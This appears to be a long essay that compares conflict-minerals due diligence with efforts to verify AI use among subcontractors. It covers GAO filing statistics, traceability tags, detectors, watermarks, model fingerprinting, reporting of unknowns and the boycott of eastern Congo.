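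Better evidence of where ore comes from exists but goes unused. German scientists developed a test that identifies an ore's origin from its chemical composition, but Rwanda has refused to apply it, questioning its reliability. In 2016, GAO noted that smelters generally relied on documents, which are open to fraud, and that industry was looking at chemical "fingerprinting" as a remedy.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) rejects the findings, arguing that isolated shipping records cannot show where or when ore was mined, while the Initiative's own auditors review hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the plant. The Initiative also told Global Witness that at least one shipment had spent more than a year in a warehouse, so ore that arrived after M23's takeover may have left the mine beforehand. These are fair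 objections to the figure of four in eight, but they do little to answer the point about mines that sell to several smelters. The Initiative also said the claim that its audits cannot ensure smelters are conflict-free is unfounded, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that a pass does not certify the metal.

ITSCI, a traceability scheme, supplies numbered tags that officials attach to bags of ore at approved mines. Four traders told Global Witness that exporters' smuggled coltan from Rubaya carried ITSCI tags, and one smuggler said that Rwandan officials brought him as many tags as he needed. ITSCI (2026) replied that it hands out tags every two weeks, in numbers based on what each mine can plausibly produce, and that Global Witness had not linked any particular shipment to conflict financing. But ITSCI recorded 184 incidents in 2025 involving implausible output or misuse of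 tags, 44 of them high-risk.

ITSCI no longer has the Initiative's recognition. ITSCI itself paused the recognition process in December 2023, arguing that outside approval made companies less careful, and it says the Initiative is now ending recognition of all such schemes. ITSCI has also suspended six exporters. Several suspended companies turned to a rival scheme, Better Mining, which does not publish its members' names and denies tagging conflict ore. By ITSCI's count, its tags covered only about half of Rwanda's official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore in 2025. Stricter checks by one scheme may therefore just move some of the trade to another.

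Gold is worse because it is so valuable for its weight. When the U.S. Treasury Department announced sanctions on Rwanda's Gasabo Gold Refinery in June 2026, it described soldiers and rebels escorting gold from M23-held areas to the refinery, including at least 60 kg in early 2026, enough to fill about three one-litre bottles. The refinery was allegedly a partner in the scheme, and a refinery is no use as a choke point if the firm that runs it is helping the smugglers.

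No one has done much to check the auditors either. Congress told the Department of Commerce to assess the audits that companies file with the SEC. In 2016 Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the expertise. The department later reviewed one year's audits, but by February 2026 it had still not sent Congress a plan for the work. Apple (2026) reports that 100 percent of the smelters it identified met its requirement for a third-party audit. Yet the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC major electronic firms allegedly sourcing conflict coltan* reports that as the fighting spread, Apple told suppliers that their smelters must stop buying the four metals from the DRC and Rwanda, because it doubted that certification schemes could still do the necessary due diligence.

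### What could play the smelter's part for AI

The companies that run the best-known models look like a natural source of independent evidence. There are only a handful of them, and each request to a model leaves a record of the account, the time and the model version. Those records can answer quite precise questions. Sehgal and colleagues matched workers' ChatGPT histories to their submissions on Prolific and could tell which individual tasks had involved ChatGPT, which no questionnaire had established.

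But those workers had agreed to hand over their histories. An AI company owes its customer confidentiality and has no relationship with a buyer three contracts away. It also knows which account sent a request but not which job the request was for, so it would need the user's help to pick out the requests for one report. Providers often delete business customers' prompts after a few weeks, and some customers arrange for them to keep nothing. Even a complete record from one provider proves only that someone used that provider. To show that a freelancer used no AI, the buyer would need records from every provider, and those would still not cover models that people run themselves.

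A freelancer can run an open-weight model on a rented server or, if the model is small enough, on a laptop, so its use can be hard to trace. Open models are good enough for most tasks in this kind of work, such as summaries, translations and reference lists.

Cloud companies could close part of this gap, since there are few of them and many users of open models rent their computers. However, a cloud company mostly sees only which machine a customer rented and for how long. It has no good reason to look at what the customer ran and strong commercial reasons not to, so its records are of almost no use for finding out who drafted chapter 4.

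Word processors and code repositories are more promising in one respect, because the work passes through them whichever model the writer used. A version history can show whether a page grew sentence by sentence or appeared all at once, but not where a pasted page came from. The supplier also controls the file.

A buyer can also require by contract that suppliers do all AI work on the job through one account that the buyer can inspect. Deloitte ran its approved code-analysis tool on the department's own licence, which in principle let the department see how the consultants used it. A single account gives good records of the AI use that goes through it, but it would not have helped with the citations in the Deloitte case, which staff formatted with other tools. The requirement is also easy to state, because any AI use outside the account is a breach.

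The prime contractor is another choke point, in the chain of work rather than the chain of technology. It receives and assembles all the text from the 105 firms in the earlier example. King Features was in that position with the summer supplement and could have checked every page. The prime contractor is a poorer choke point than a smelter because it receives finished text without the records behind it, and it may not want to find undisclosed AI use. But it is the only firm that sees all of the work, so it is the sensible place to run any checks that need only the text.

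### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector is a program, usually a trained model, that estimates from the wording whether an AI wrote a passage. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI reported that its own identified 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, and withdrew it in 2023. That year Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English-exam essays by non-native speakers, which on average flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written.

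The best commercial detectors have improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Pangram hardly ever mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and it was the only one that could keep false alarms to 1 in 200 without missing much AI text. At the cancer journals, 0.22 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT were flagged, which gives a false-alarm rate from real use.

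A low rate of false alarms can still produce many wrong accusations if few people use AI. Suppose a client checks 10,000 texts, 1 percent of which are AI-written, with a detector that catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. It flags 90 of the 100 AI texts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than half of the flagged texts are human-written.

In general, if u is the share of texts that are AI-written, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then

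share of flags that are wrong = (1 − u)f / [(1 − u)f + us].

| AI-written texts | False-alarm rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 90 | 22 | 20% |
| 40% | 1% | 3,600 | 60 | 2% |
| 40% | 0.22% | 3,600 | 13 | 0.4% |

At 40 percent use, even the weaker detector is rarely wrong when it flags a text. So detectors work well in trades where AI is common and badly where it is rare, while a supplier's "no" is more reliable where AI is rare.

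The two kinds of evidence therefore work well together. In the earlier case, 40 percent of suppliers use AI and half of those deny it, so a "no" has a 25 percent chance of being false. If the detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate then passes the text, that chance falls to about 3 percent. If it flags the text, the chance rises to about 97 percent. These figures depend heavily on the catch rate, which a supplier may lower a lot by rewording the text before delivery. With a catch rate of 30 percent, a "no" followed by a clean result still has a 19 percent chance of being false.

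The detector also looks only for AI wording, while a disclosure clause covers other uses of AI too. Marco Buscaglia asked a chatbot for book titles, and a list of titles gives a detector little text to analyse. The brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* might well have looked human too, since lawyers had written it around the AI-made outline. AI used for research, structure or data analysis leaves no trace in the wording, so it is more productive to check the facts, starting with whether the references exist.

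For these reasons, a flag should lead only to a question. Non-native writers are most at risk when a client treats it as proof. If the contract permits ordinary AI use, the flag matters only when it contradicts the note that came with the work. Even then, the supplier may have a simple explanation, such as a grammar tool that rewrote more than the writer realised.

### Watermarks and provenance records

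A watermark is a pattern that the AI company puts into the text as the model writes it. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves before the model chooses each word, then nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured half.

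In ordinary writing, about 100 of 200 words would fall in that half by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 is nearly six standard deviations above that, and the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in ten million. That is far lower than any detector's false-alarm rate, and because it comes from arithmetic, it does not vary with the writer's first language.

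The evidence weakens quickly in shorter or edited texts. If 14 of 20 words come from the favoured half, the proportion is still 70 percent, but about 6 percent of unmarked passages would score at least as high. If a writer replaces enough of the 200 words to bring the count down to 120, about 3 in 1,000 unmarked texts would score at least as high. That is still informative for one text, but it would produce regular false alarms across thousands.

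Google has put a related watermark, SynthID, into text from its Gemini models, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a trial on nearly 20 million responses showed no loss of quality. The drawback for a buyer is that a watermark identifies only one company's output, so text without Google's mark may be written by a person or by a model that Google does not run. Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce a watermark, because whoever runs the model controls the software that would add it. Detecting a watermark is therefore strong evidence of AI use, but its absence is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

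Under the Content Credentials standard, which many camera makers and software companies support, a program attaches a signed provenance note to a file stating what created or edited it. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the note. This suits photographs and illustrations as long as every program along the way keeps the note, but many do not. Copying a paragraph into another document also loses the note. Less formally, some AI coding tools add a line naming themselves to the record of each change to the code. A client who receives the full history can search for those lines, though any developer can switch them off.

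### Work logs and visits

Logs are the closest equivalent to a smelter's stock records because they show how the work was done. A buyer might ask for a document's version history, the prompts and replies from any AI tool, or a writer's notes and drafts. Xu and Malkin's record of copying and pasting led them to suspect many workers who denied using AI, but they could not confirm their suspicions. Pasted text can come from a worker's own notes, and someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it out leaves a history that looks like ordinary writing.

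Logs are more useful for confirming an honest supplier's account than for catching a dishonest one. A translator who discloses a machine first draft can show the client the draft and her corrections, so the client can see how much she checked. But logs can intrude on privacy. They may include other clients' material, and most freelancers would not accept having every keystroke recorded for a job that pays a few hundred dollars.

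An on-site auditor can read the firm's AI policy, check its software subscriptions, compare its account of a finished job with the files, and interview the people who did the work. This should reveal which tools the firm pays for and where its practice differs from its policy. It would mostly miss free tools on personal phones, a serious omission because many employees use them. On-site audits are also impractical at tier 3, where subcontractors may work from home.

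Plausibility checks used in mining also work fairly well for writing. A mine can produce only so much ore, and a writer can produce only so many careful pages in a week. A client who sees only its own order won't notice when a writer's total is too high, just as a smelter's auditor who sees only that smelter's purchases won't notice when a mine's is. A freelance marketplace or an agency that handles all of a writer's orders could notice, but the check would also flag fast writers and those with undeclared helpers.

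### Finding out which model is behind a product

Some buyers need to know which model a tool runs on, for instance because a government has excluded one company's products, as the US government did with Claude. They can test the tool directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), sent the same prompts many times to a reference copy of a model and to a commercial service that claimed to run it, then tested statistically whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. Of the 31 services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

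A mismatch need not mean fraud, since a service may have compressed the model to save money or changed a setting. The tester chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, and the chance of detecting a real difference depends on the number of samples. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected an average of 77 percent of the altered models the researchers tried.

That method works only when there is a claim to test. A buyer who doesn't know which model a product uses can try fingerprinting, which compares the product's answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models. Pasquini and colleagues' *LLMmap* (2025) identified 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy from as few as eight questions. Real products are harder to identify, since a company may have trained the model further on its own data or put several models behind one interface. Fingerprint libraries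 also go out of date with each new release. Fingerprinting doesn't work on a finished report, because the buyer can't put questions to it.

So far, hidden base models have come to light by more ordinary means. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, released a model under its own name, Composer 2. A user inspecting the tool's requests soon noticed an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed it had started from Kimi and said most of the computing power behind the final model had gone into its own further training. One of its founders admitted the announcement should have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot said the use was licensed through a company that hosts its models.

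Cursor broke no promise to its customers by building Composer 2 on Kimi, and its further training may well have made a different and better product. But the undisclosed base model is a problem for suppliers who have to report what they used. A software subcontractor asked to name its model would have written "Composer 2" in good faith, and every firm above it would have passed that on. Cursor knew about Kimi but was outside the chain of subcontracts, and the connection came out because of a leftover label.

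If a government barred one country's models from its contract work, a contractor would have to know the base model of every AI tool its subcontractors use, including tools like Cursor's. The surest way to find out would be to make the tool vendors declare it, because vendors, unlike subcontractors, know which base models their tools use, and there are far fewer of them.

### When the evidence itself is fabricated

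Nearly all of these checks rely at some point on a file from the supplier, and AI has made convincing files much easier to produce. In *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, Robles (2026) reported in August that a US appeals board had found signs of AI-falsified documents in a contractor's claim for payment. A legal expert told Robles that the government was "fully unprepared for how bad" such procurement fraud would get. The same tools could produce plausible prompts, rough drafts or a subcontractor's attestation.

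A buyer should therefore prefer records that do not pass through the supplier's hands, such as the logs of an account the buyer owns or an export that an AI company sends directly with the user's consent. Digital signatures help to show that nobody has changed a file, but not that the file belongs to the job in question. According to the traders, the tags in Rwanda were often genuine but had been fraudulently put on the bags. Likewise, a freelancer could send an authentic log from one account after doing the work in another.

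A conversation with the person who did the work is harder to fake and needs no special software. Soon after delivery, an editor can ask a writer where a particular figure came from or why she left out an obvious source. A writer who used AI carefully will be able to answer, but that is acceptable because the buyer is mainly worried about writers who did not check the AI's output. At tier 3, only the firm that hired the writer can easily have this conversation.

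## Reporting what cannot be determined

After sending reminders and checking answers, a prime contractor still has to tell the buyer about the firms that never answered and the answers it could not confirm. Companies covered by the minerals rule have had to do the same every year since 2014. In 2023, more than half of them still reported that they could not tell where their metal came from, and the rule gave them little reason to report anything else.

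### A label with an expiry date

A company that used the SEC's temporary label "DRC conflict undeterminable" still had to name the products, report whatever it had learned about smelters and countries of origin, and describe how it would improve its inquiry, as Maciá (2023) explains in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*.

Once the label expired, a company that still did not know would have had to describe its products as having "not been found" to be conflict free, as would a company that knew its tin had funded a militia. But the appeals court rejected that wording weeks before the first reports were due, and the labels became optional, so the expiry date never had any effect. A company can report every year, in its own words and without an audit, that it does not know.

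### Ten years of filings

GAO measured the results by reading a random sample of filings each year. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, it read 100 filings from each year, out of 1,057, 1,005 and 1,017 respectively. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) is about 0.098.

GAO's 2024 report on the SEC rule covers ten years of results for the first step, the inquiry into country of origin. The percentages are shares of the companies that made this inquiry, as nearly all filers did. The remaining companies gave no clear answer.

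| Year of filing | Companies filing | Metal may come from the DRC region | No sign of the region, or scrap | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 4% | 26% | 67% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 29% | 20% | 42% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 25% | 24% | 41% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 32% | 21% | 34% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 38% | 18% | 27% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 35% | 15% | 36% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 42% | 16% | 29% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 41% | 25% | 31% |
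| 2022 | 1,005 | 35% | 15% | 41% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 47% | 16% | 33% |

Companies learned something after the first year. Since then, the share of companies that could not tell has varied between 27 and 42 percent, with no clear trend.

GAO's best-known figures, such as the 62 percent of companies that could not determine origin in 2023, are shares of the companies that did due diligence, the more thorough second step. Multiplying such a figure by the percentage of all filers that did due diligence converts it to a share of all filers.

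| | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filers that did due diligence | 79% | 78% | 89% | 94% |
| Of those, could not determine origin | 67% | 44% | 53% | 62% |
| Could not determine origin, as a share of all filers | 53% | 34% | 47% | 58% |

The 2015 figures come from GAO's 2016 report, and those for 2020 and 2022 come from its 2021 and 2023 reports on SEC filings. The rise from 53 to 62 percent between 2022 and 2023 could easily be chance, because two samples of this size must differ by about 14 points to be significantly different. The 18-point rise since 2020 is significant, but the share was lowest in 2020 of the four years. The safest conclusion is that about half of the companies that investigate still cannot tell, and that eight years of practice did not clearly reduce that share.

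Due diligence also left more companies unsure than the first inquiry did. In 2023, 33 percent could not tell after the first inquiry, compared with 58 percent of all filers after due diligence. This makes sense because the first inquiry requires only a reason to believe that some of a company's metal might come from the region, and a single smelter on a supplier's form can provide one. Due diligence is supposed to establish where the metal in the company's own products came from, which the supplier's form seldom shows.

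Even fewer companies could determine whether the metal had financed armed groups, which was what Congress wanted to know. About 97 percent of those that did due diligence in 2015 could not. Only 3 percent could in 2022, and 15 percent could in 2023. In those two years, every company that reached a conclusion reported that its metal had not helped armed groups. Industry representatives told GAO that companies hesitate to make that claim unless they are fully certain.

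GAO described its October 2024 report as its last under the law that required the series, so its figures end with the 2023 filings, although companies still have to file.

### Companies that do not file

None of these percentages includes companies that should have filed and did not. The SEC expected nearly 6,000 companies to file, and about 1,300 did. Schwartz (2015) told Congress in *Written Statement of Jeff Schwartz* that the gap suggested significant noncompliance, because the SEC had reasonably based its forecast on the number of firms in the industries most likely to use the metals. Some of the other 4,700 probably had no duty to file, but nobody knows how many.

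The number of filers then fell by 24 percent between 2014 and 2022, before rising by 12 in 2023. SEC officials pointed to mergers and to companies leaving the stock market. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies may also have stopped because they did not expect the SEC to act. Walmart filed nothing in 2017 and gave no explanation, according to *When They’re Not Worried About Regulations, Companies Aren’t Worried About Conflict Minerals* (2017), an article by Responsible Sourcing Network, a campaign group that scores the filings. The statistics include companies that file and admit they do not know, but omit those that never file, which are less open.

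### Which companies could not tell

The 2016 study by Kim and Davis covered every report filed in the first two years, about 1,300 a year. They counted 77 percent of companies in 2014 and 79 percent in 2015 as unable to determine where their minerals came from. Only 1 percent could certify with near certainty that their products were conflict free.

Companies with large, dispersed supply chains did worse, and so did larger and older companies. Companies with subsidiaries in many countries were 29 percent less likely to have reason to believe that their products were conflict free. Neither a public commitment to social issues nor the amount spent on due diligence made a measurable difference, according to *Conflict minerals and firms’ ignorance over their supply chains*, a summary of the study by The Journalist's Resource. Companies based outside the US were about 22 percent less likely to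 admit that they could not verify origins, which might mean that they knew more or that they were less forthcoming.

Their 79 percent for 2015 is well above the 53 percent of filers that GAO's figures imply for that year. Companies no longer had to use the SEC's labels, so each researcher had to decide what a vague filing meant, and estimates of how much a chain can reveal depend partly on those decisions. Maciá, who classified all 3,834 filings from 2014 to 2016, counted a company as at risk if it listed even one uncertified smelter that was in the region or bought from it, whatever the company itself concluded. By her count, the undeterminable share of filings fell from about 71 percent in 2014 to about 43 percent in 2016.

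### Unable to find out, or under no pressure to

Companies may keep reporting that they cannot tell because nobody in their position could, or because the report carries no penalty and lets them stop looking. The difference matters to a buyer asking about AI. If the information cannot be obtained, a penalty for not having it only punishes honest firms, but if firms have stopped looking, a penalty might make them start again.

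Kim and Davis believed that companies were being honest about what they could not determine, and wrote that companies could not be reasonably certain about processes "three or more steps removed" from them. Their results fit that view, since complexity predicted failure and money did not prevent it. In 2023, 66 percent of companies told the SEC that complex chains or a lack of information about specific products caused difficulty. Even Intel, the only one of 155 companies that the campaign group As You Sow credited with a conflict-free product line, wrote in its 2016 filing that it could not certify all its products.

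But companies also published less than they knew. Schwartz read the reports of more than 200 large companies and found that 134 had checked their smelters against the list of audited ones, yet only 50 disclosed the smelters' names. Many argued that they had nothing to report because they could not link a particular smelter to a particular product. Others made little effort to check. Maciá describes a 2016 filing by Tenaris, a steel pipe maker. The company found that tungsten from a named smelter came from Rwanda but did not report that the smelter had passed its audit, although another company's filing from the same season listed it as compliant.

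Maciá's figures also show that many companies' early uncertainty was temporary. Among companies that filed in all three years, the share at risk of using conflict minerals rose from 6.5 to 36.9 percent. Nearly 93 percent of the moves into that group were by companies that had been uncertain. She found no sign that the companies had added suppliers linked to the conflict, so they had most likely kept asking. By contrast, companies claiming to be conflict free scored 22 points lower on Responsible Sourcing Network's 100-point ratings of due diligence, which suggests that some found nothing because they had barely looked.

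In April 2017, SEC staff decided to stop enforcing due diligence, which offers a rough test of whether pressure matters. Responsible Sourcing Network scored 206 companies that year, and 80 percent did worse than the year before. The average score for identifying products that contained the metals fell by more than a third, as Sustainable Brands reported in *Corporate Performance Falls Short on Supply Chain Due Diligence for Conflict Materials*. Responsible Sourcing Network blamed the weaker threat of enforcement. However, it campaigns for the rule and sets its own criteria, and the filings were due less than two months after the announcement, so companies had probably finished most of the work they described. In GAO's figures, the share of companies that could not tell kept falling until 2018, and 94 percent of filers still did due diligence in 2023. The 94 percent figure is less impressive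 than it sounds, because Schwartz found that companies ran the two steps as a single supplier survey.

Comparing companies that use the same supplier would give better evidence. If one can trace a part and another cannot, the second could have found out. The court's ruling prevented another test, in which large companies would have lost the undeterminable label two years before small ones. If large companies had then suddenly begun to identify their sources while small ones had not, the label would have been an excuse.

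The most direct test is to properly investigate a random sample of the unknowns. For AI use, a buyer can do this at little cost by having someone phone 10 randomly chosen firms that did not answer. If 7 of them explain how they did the work, most of the missing answers were due to a lack of effort by whoever was asking, although a sample of 10 gives only a rough figure.

The minerals evidence suggests that both explanations are partly true. Companies often could not trace metal to a mine, but they also did not need to publish the part of the route they had traced. AI use should be easier to determine in one respect, because someone at the bottom of the chain usually knows whether a chatbot helped. The main exceptions are embedded AI, which a user may not notice, and a model hidden behind another company's product. Otherwise, "undeterminable" will mostly mean that nobody asked, the worker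 did not reply, or the worker was asked too late to remember.

### Accepting unknowns, itemising them or presuming the worst

The minerals rule, as it now operates, lets companies report that they could not determine an answer if they describe how they searched. This costs little and does not push companies into claiming more than they know. But it treats a company that lost track of one supplier the same as one that lost track of 500.

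Software buyers have a stricter model in the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, including components inside other components. The US Commerce Department's 2021 minimum standard for these lists requires the author to mark "known unknowns" by distinguishing a component that contains nothing further from one whose contents the author has not established. Readers should assume that a list is incomplete unless its author states otherwise. Under an equivalent rule for AI disclosure, a blank would no longer mean "none". A translator who hired nobody would write "no subcontractors", and an agency that had not checked would write "not known".

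The EU asks for something similar from banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors that the service depends on, with a number showing how far down the chain each one is. In a 2024 trial, EU supervisors analysed nearly 1,000 registers, and only 6.5 percent passed all 116 data checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five, so many firms had only a few mistakes to correct. But even regulated firms with compliance departments struggled to fill in the form, so small subcontractors would need a much shorter one.

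Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, US customs officers presume that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, involve forced labour. To bring the goods in, importers must either provide "clear and convincing evidence" to the contrary, a higher standard than more likely than not, or show that the goods have no connection to the region or a listed company. Goods that an importer cannot trace may therefore be kept out, which gives importers good reason to collect records from every tier before shipping.

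This approach is hard to apply to AI use. The presumption depends on a link to a place or a company, and AI use has no such link unless a government has banned a particular vendor. An importer can also use invoices and production records to show that cotton came from another country, but a writer has no similar way to prove that she did not use a chatbot. A client who refused to pay without such proof would mainly penalise people who had told the truth.

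A milder presumption would work better. A contract should require firms to itemise what they don't know, and should presume AI use, but not misconduct, in any part of the job for which they have no answer. The client could then check that part as AI-assisted work, starting with the references. Suppliers would not have to prove that no AI was used, and a supplier who wanted to avoid the extra questions could provide the missing note.

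### What vague disclosure looks like

When no form is prescribed, most companies write in general terms. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify the AI statements in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8 percent in 2020. Only 4.3 percent contained disclosure of that risk that Jaworski and Sutton called substantive, meaning it gave a specific mechanism and concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

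One example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business", which would fit almost any company. In an example of a substantive statement, a company gives the sum it has set aside, the number of AI systems it will bring into line with the EU's AI Act, and the deadline. Most statements fell in between, naming an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining what might go wrong or what the company was doing about it. In 2025, 65 reports indicated that the company relied on an outside AI provider but did not name the provider.

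The figures are approximate, because the classifier had difficulty with the finer categories and one person labelled the passages used to test it. Annual reports are also written for shareholders, not clients. But the possible reasons Jaworski and Sutton give for the vagueness would apply to subcontractors too. A firm may lack the information, may only want to signal that it is aware of the issue, or may fear liability if it is specific.

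*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with rules that require AI developers to disclose their training data. The disclosures often lack the information needed to achieve the rule's stated purpose. A client needs to know which pages to check and whether confidential material left the chain, and a form that requests an "AI policy" would not provide that information.

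### A model report for 105 firms

In the running example, the client commissions a long study, and 105 firms work on it below the prime contractor. Each firm cooperates with probability 0.8, 40 percent of the firms use AI, and half of those deny it. After rounding, 58 firms answer, and 12 of them report using AI while 46 report none.

The prime contractor cannot report "58 of 105", because it does not know that there are 105 firms. It learns about firms further down only when the firms above them answer. Its 5 direct suppliers are on its books. The 4 that answer name 16 subcontractors, and the 13 of those that answer name another 52. The prime contractor therefore knows of 73 firms and has heard from 58, a response rate of 79 percent. The true coverage is 55 percent, because another 32 firms are below firms that did not answer and were never named. The response rate can therefore be high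 even when many firms are missing, just as the minerals statistics leave out companies that never file.

A useful report would show the known firms and the estimated ones separately. The split by kind of evidence is invented for the example.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms identified | 5 | 16 | 52 | 73 |
| Answered | 4 | 13 | 41 | 58 |
| Did not answer | 1 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
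| Estimated firms nobody has named | 0 | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| **What the firms that answered reported** | | | | |
| Used AI on the job | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Used no AI | 3 | 10 | 33 | 46 |
| **Evidence for those answers** | | | | |
| Records that the client can inspect | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Statement by the person who did the work | 1 | 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Statement by a manager only | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |

The estimate of 32 assumes that the firms that did not answer use as many subcontractors as those that did, and the report should state that assumption. Asking each firm to name its subcontractors before work starts would give a count instead of an estimate.

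Below the table, the prime contractor would write a summary: "We identified 73 firms and received answers from 58. Twelve used AI, and the attached list gives the system, task and data for each. Forty-six reported no AI use, and we hold records for only some of them. We estimate that another 32 firms worked on the study, and we have no information about them." If the contractor had good figures for the trade, it could apply the one-in-four rate from the earlier calculation and add that 11 or 12 of the 46 denials are probably false.

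A list of unknowns would follow, arranged by part of the study so that the client knows where to look.

| Part of the study | What is unknown | Reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 4, literature summary | Whether AI drafted it | The tier-2 firm ignored three reminders | A call to the writer |
| Chapter 6, case studies | Who wrote it | The tier-1 firm has not named its subcontractors | That firm's list of subcontractors |
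| Appendix B, translated interviews | Which model the translation service uses | The vendor does not disclose it | A written answer from the vendor |
| Chapter 9, cost tables | Whether AI produced any figures | The freelancer does not remember | The spreadsheet's version history |

When a report explains why something could not be determined, it should distinguish between a firm that did not answer, one that did not know and one that refused to say, because each needs a different follow-up. It should also list refusals separately because a firm may have a legitimate reason to refuse, such as a duty of confidence to another client.

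The number of firms is an imperfect measure of coverage, because one of the 15 firms that did not answer might have written a third of the study while another drew a single map. The prime contractor could also report the share of pages whose authors have answered, which is closer to what the client cares about. Schwartz found the same weakness in the minerals reports, where companies listed affected products under categories too broad for a shopper to use, such as "apparel" or "household products".

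A contractor that submits this report will look worse than a competitor that writes "we use AI responsibly", so the client has to require the same form from every bidder. Some evidence suggests that candour need not hurt a company. Maciá found that companies disclosing a higher risk of using conflict minerals had better revenues and stock returns than those claiming a clean supply chain, and suggested that customers and investors saw the admission as honest. Other differences between the companies may explain part of that result. The client can also promise that an itemised unknown will lead to questions, and that a blank that later turns out to hide AI use will count as a breach.

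## Deciding what to do about a finding, including withdrawal

The client in the running example now knows of 12 firms that used AI. Another 46 reported none, and it has heard nothing from the other 47. It has to decide what to do about all of them. Metal buyers faced similar decisions after 2010, and many stopped buying from eastern Congo altogether. Economists have studied the results in detail, but hardly anyone has studied how buyers respond to undisclosed AI use.

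### The choices

The client can accept the AI use and record it. This is enough if the contract allows the use and someone checked the output. The record will also help if the model later turns out to be faulty. Since the supplier isn't penalized, it will probably disclose its AI use next time. But if nobody checked the output, recording the use won't fix any errors in it.

Correcting the work removes the errors whether or not anyone lied about them. Deloitte replaced its report for the Australian employment department and agreed to repay part of its fee. Correction is also possible when AI use remains unconfirmed, since an editor can check the references in a chapter whose author never replied. However, it does not prevent the same problems in the next job.

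To prevent a repeat, the client can ask the supplier to change how it works, for example by keeping notes on AI use or having a person look up every reference. The OECD guidance that companies follow for minerals favours this approach. Under it, a buyer may keep trading while a supplier reduces a risk, or suspend trade in the meantime, and should normally end the relationship only after those efforts fail. If a supplier is probably buying from armed groups, however, the buyer should suspend or drop it at once. Asking for changes works best when the buyer matters to the supplier. A freelancer who earns a few hundred dollars a year from a client has little reason to change her habits.

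Replacing the supplier makes sense if it lied when asked or refuses to change. In 2023 Apple removed 14 smelters and refiners that would not join or complete an audit or otherwise fell short of its requirements. Because Apple removed each one for a specific failure, the others still had a reason to pass. Replacement makes less sense when a supplier has openly disclosed its AI use. By the earlier estimate, a new supplier that says "no AI" still has a one-in-four chance of using it, so the client may end up with AI use it doesn't know about.

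Finally, the client can exit the market, which means leaving a whole region, type of supplier or tool. A government ban on a named vendor may require this, and it is reasonable when nearly everyone in the category carries a risk too serious to tolerate while they fix it. Exit is quick because it requires no evidence about individual suppliers, but this also means that suppliers who did nothing wrong lose the business.

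### The boycott of eastern Congo's minerals

The Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, and buyers left the conflict zones long before the first company reports were due in 2014. The act threatened companies with bad publicity, and Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018, *More legislation, more violence?*) write that many stopped buying from these zones instead of documenting their whole supply chain. Parker and Vadheim gave the same explanation in an early draft of their study of the law (2014, *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*), writing that avoiding the entire region was the easiest way to report being conflict-free. Leaving also cost buyers little. By one estimate in that draft, the DRC supplied 15 to 20 percent of the world's tantalum but only 6 to 8 percent of its tin, 2 to 4 percent of its tungsten and less than 1 percent of its gold.

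Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, made matters worse by banning artisanal mining, done by hand with simple tools, in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Official tin exports from one of them, North Kivu, fell to zero. Three weeks after the ban ended, an electronics industry coalition whose members included Apple, HP and Dell stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their ore had not funded the conflict. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there. Some Chinese companies kept buying, at up to 80 percent below world prices.

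Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin (2025), in *Supply Chain Due Diligence*, report that exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the DRC and its neighbours dropped by 76 percent after the law, including exports to countries that had no such rule. They attribute about a quarter of the drop to traders sending minerals through "legal havens", where secrecy laws make it hard to find out who sold what to whom. Prices at the mine fell by about 16 percent, so honest miners earned less for the same ore and traders willing to hide its origin could buy it more cheaply.

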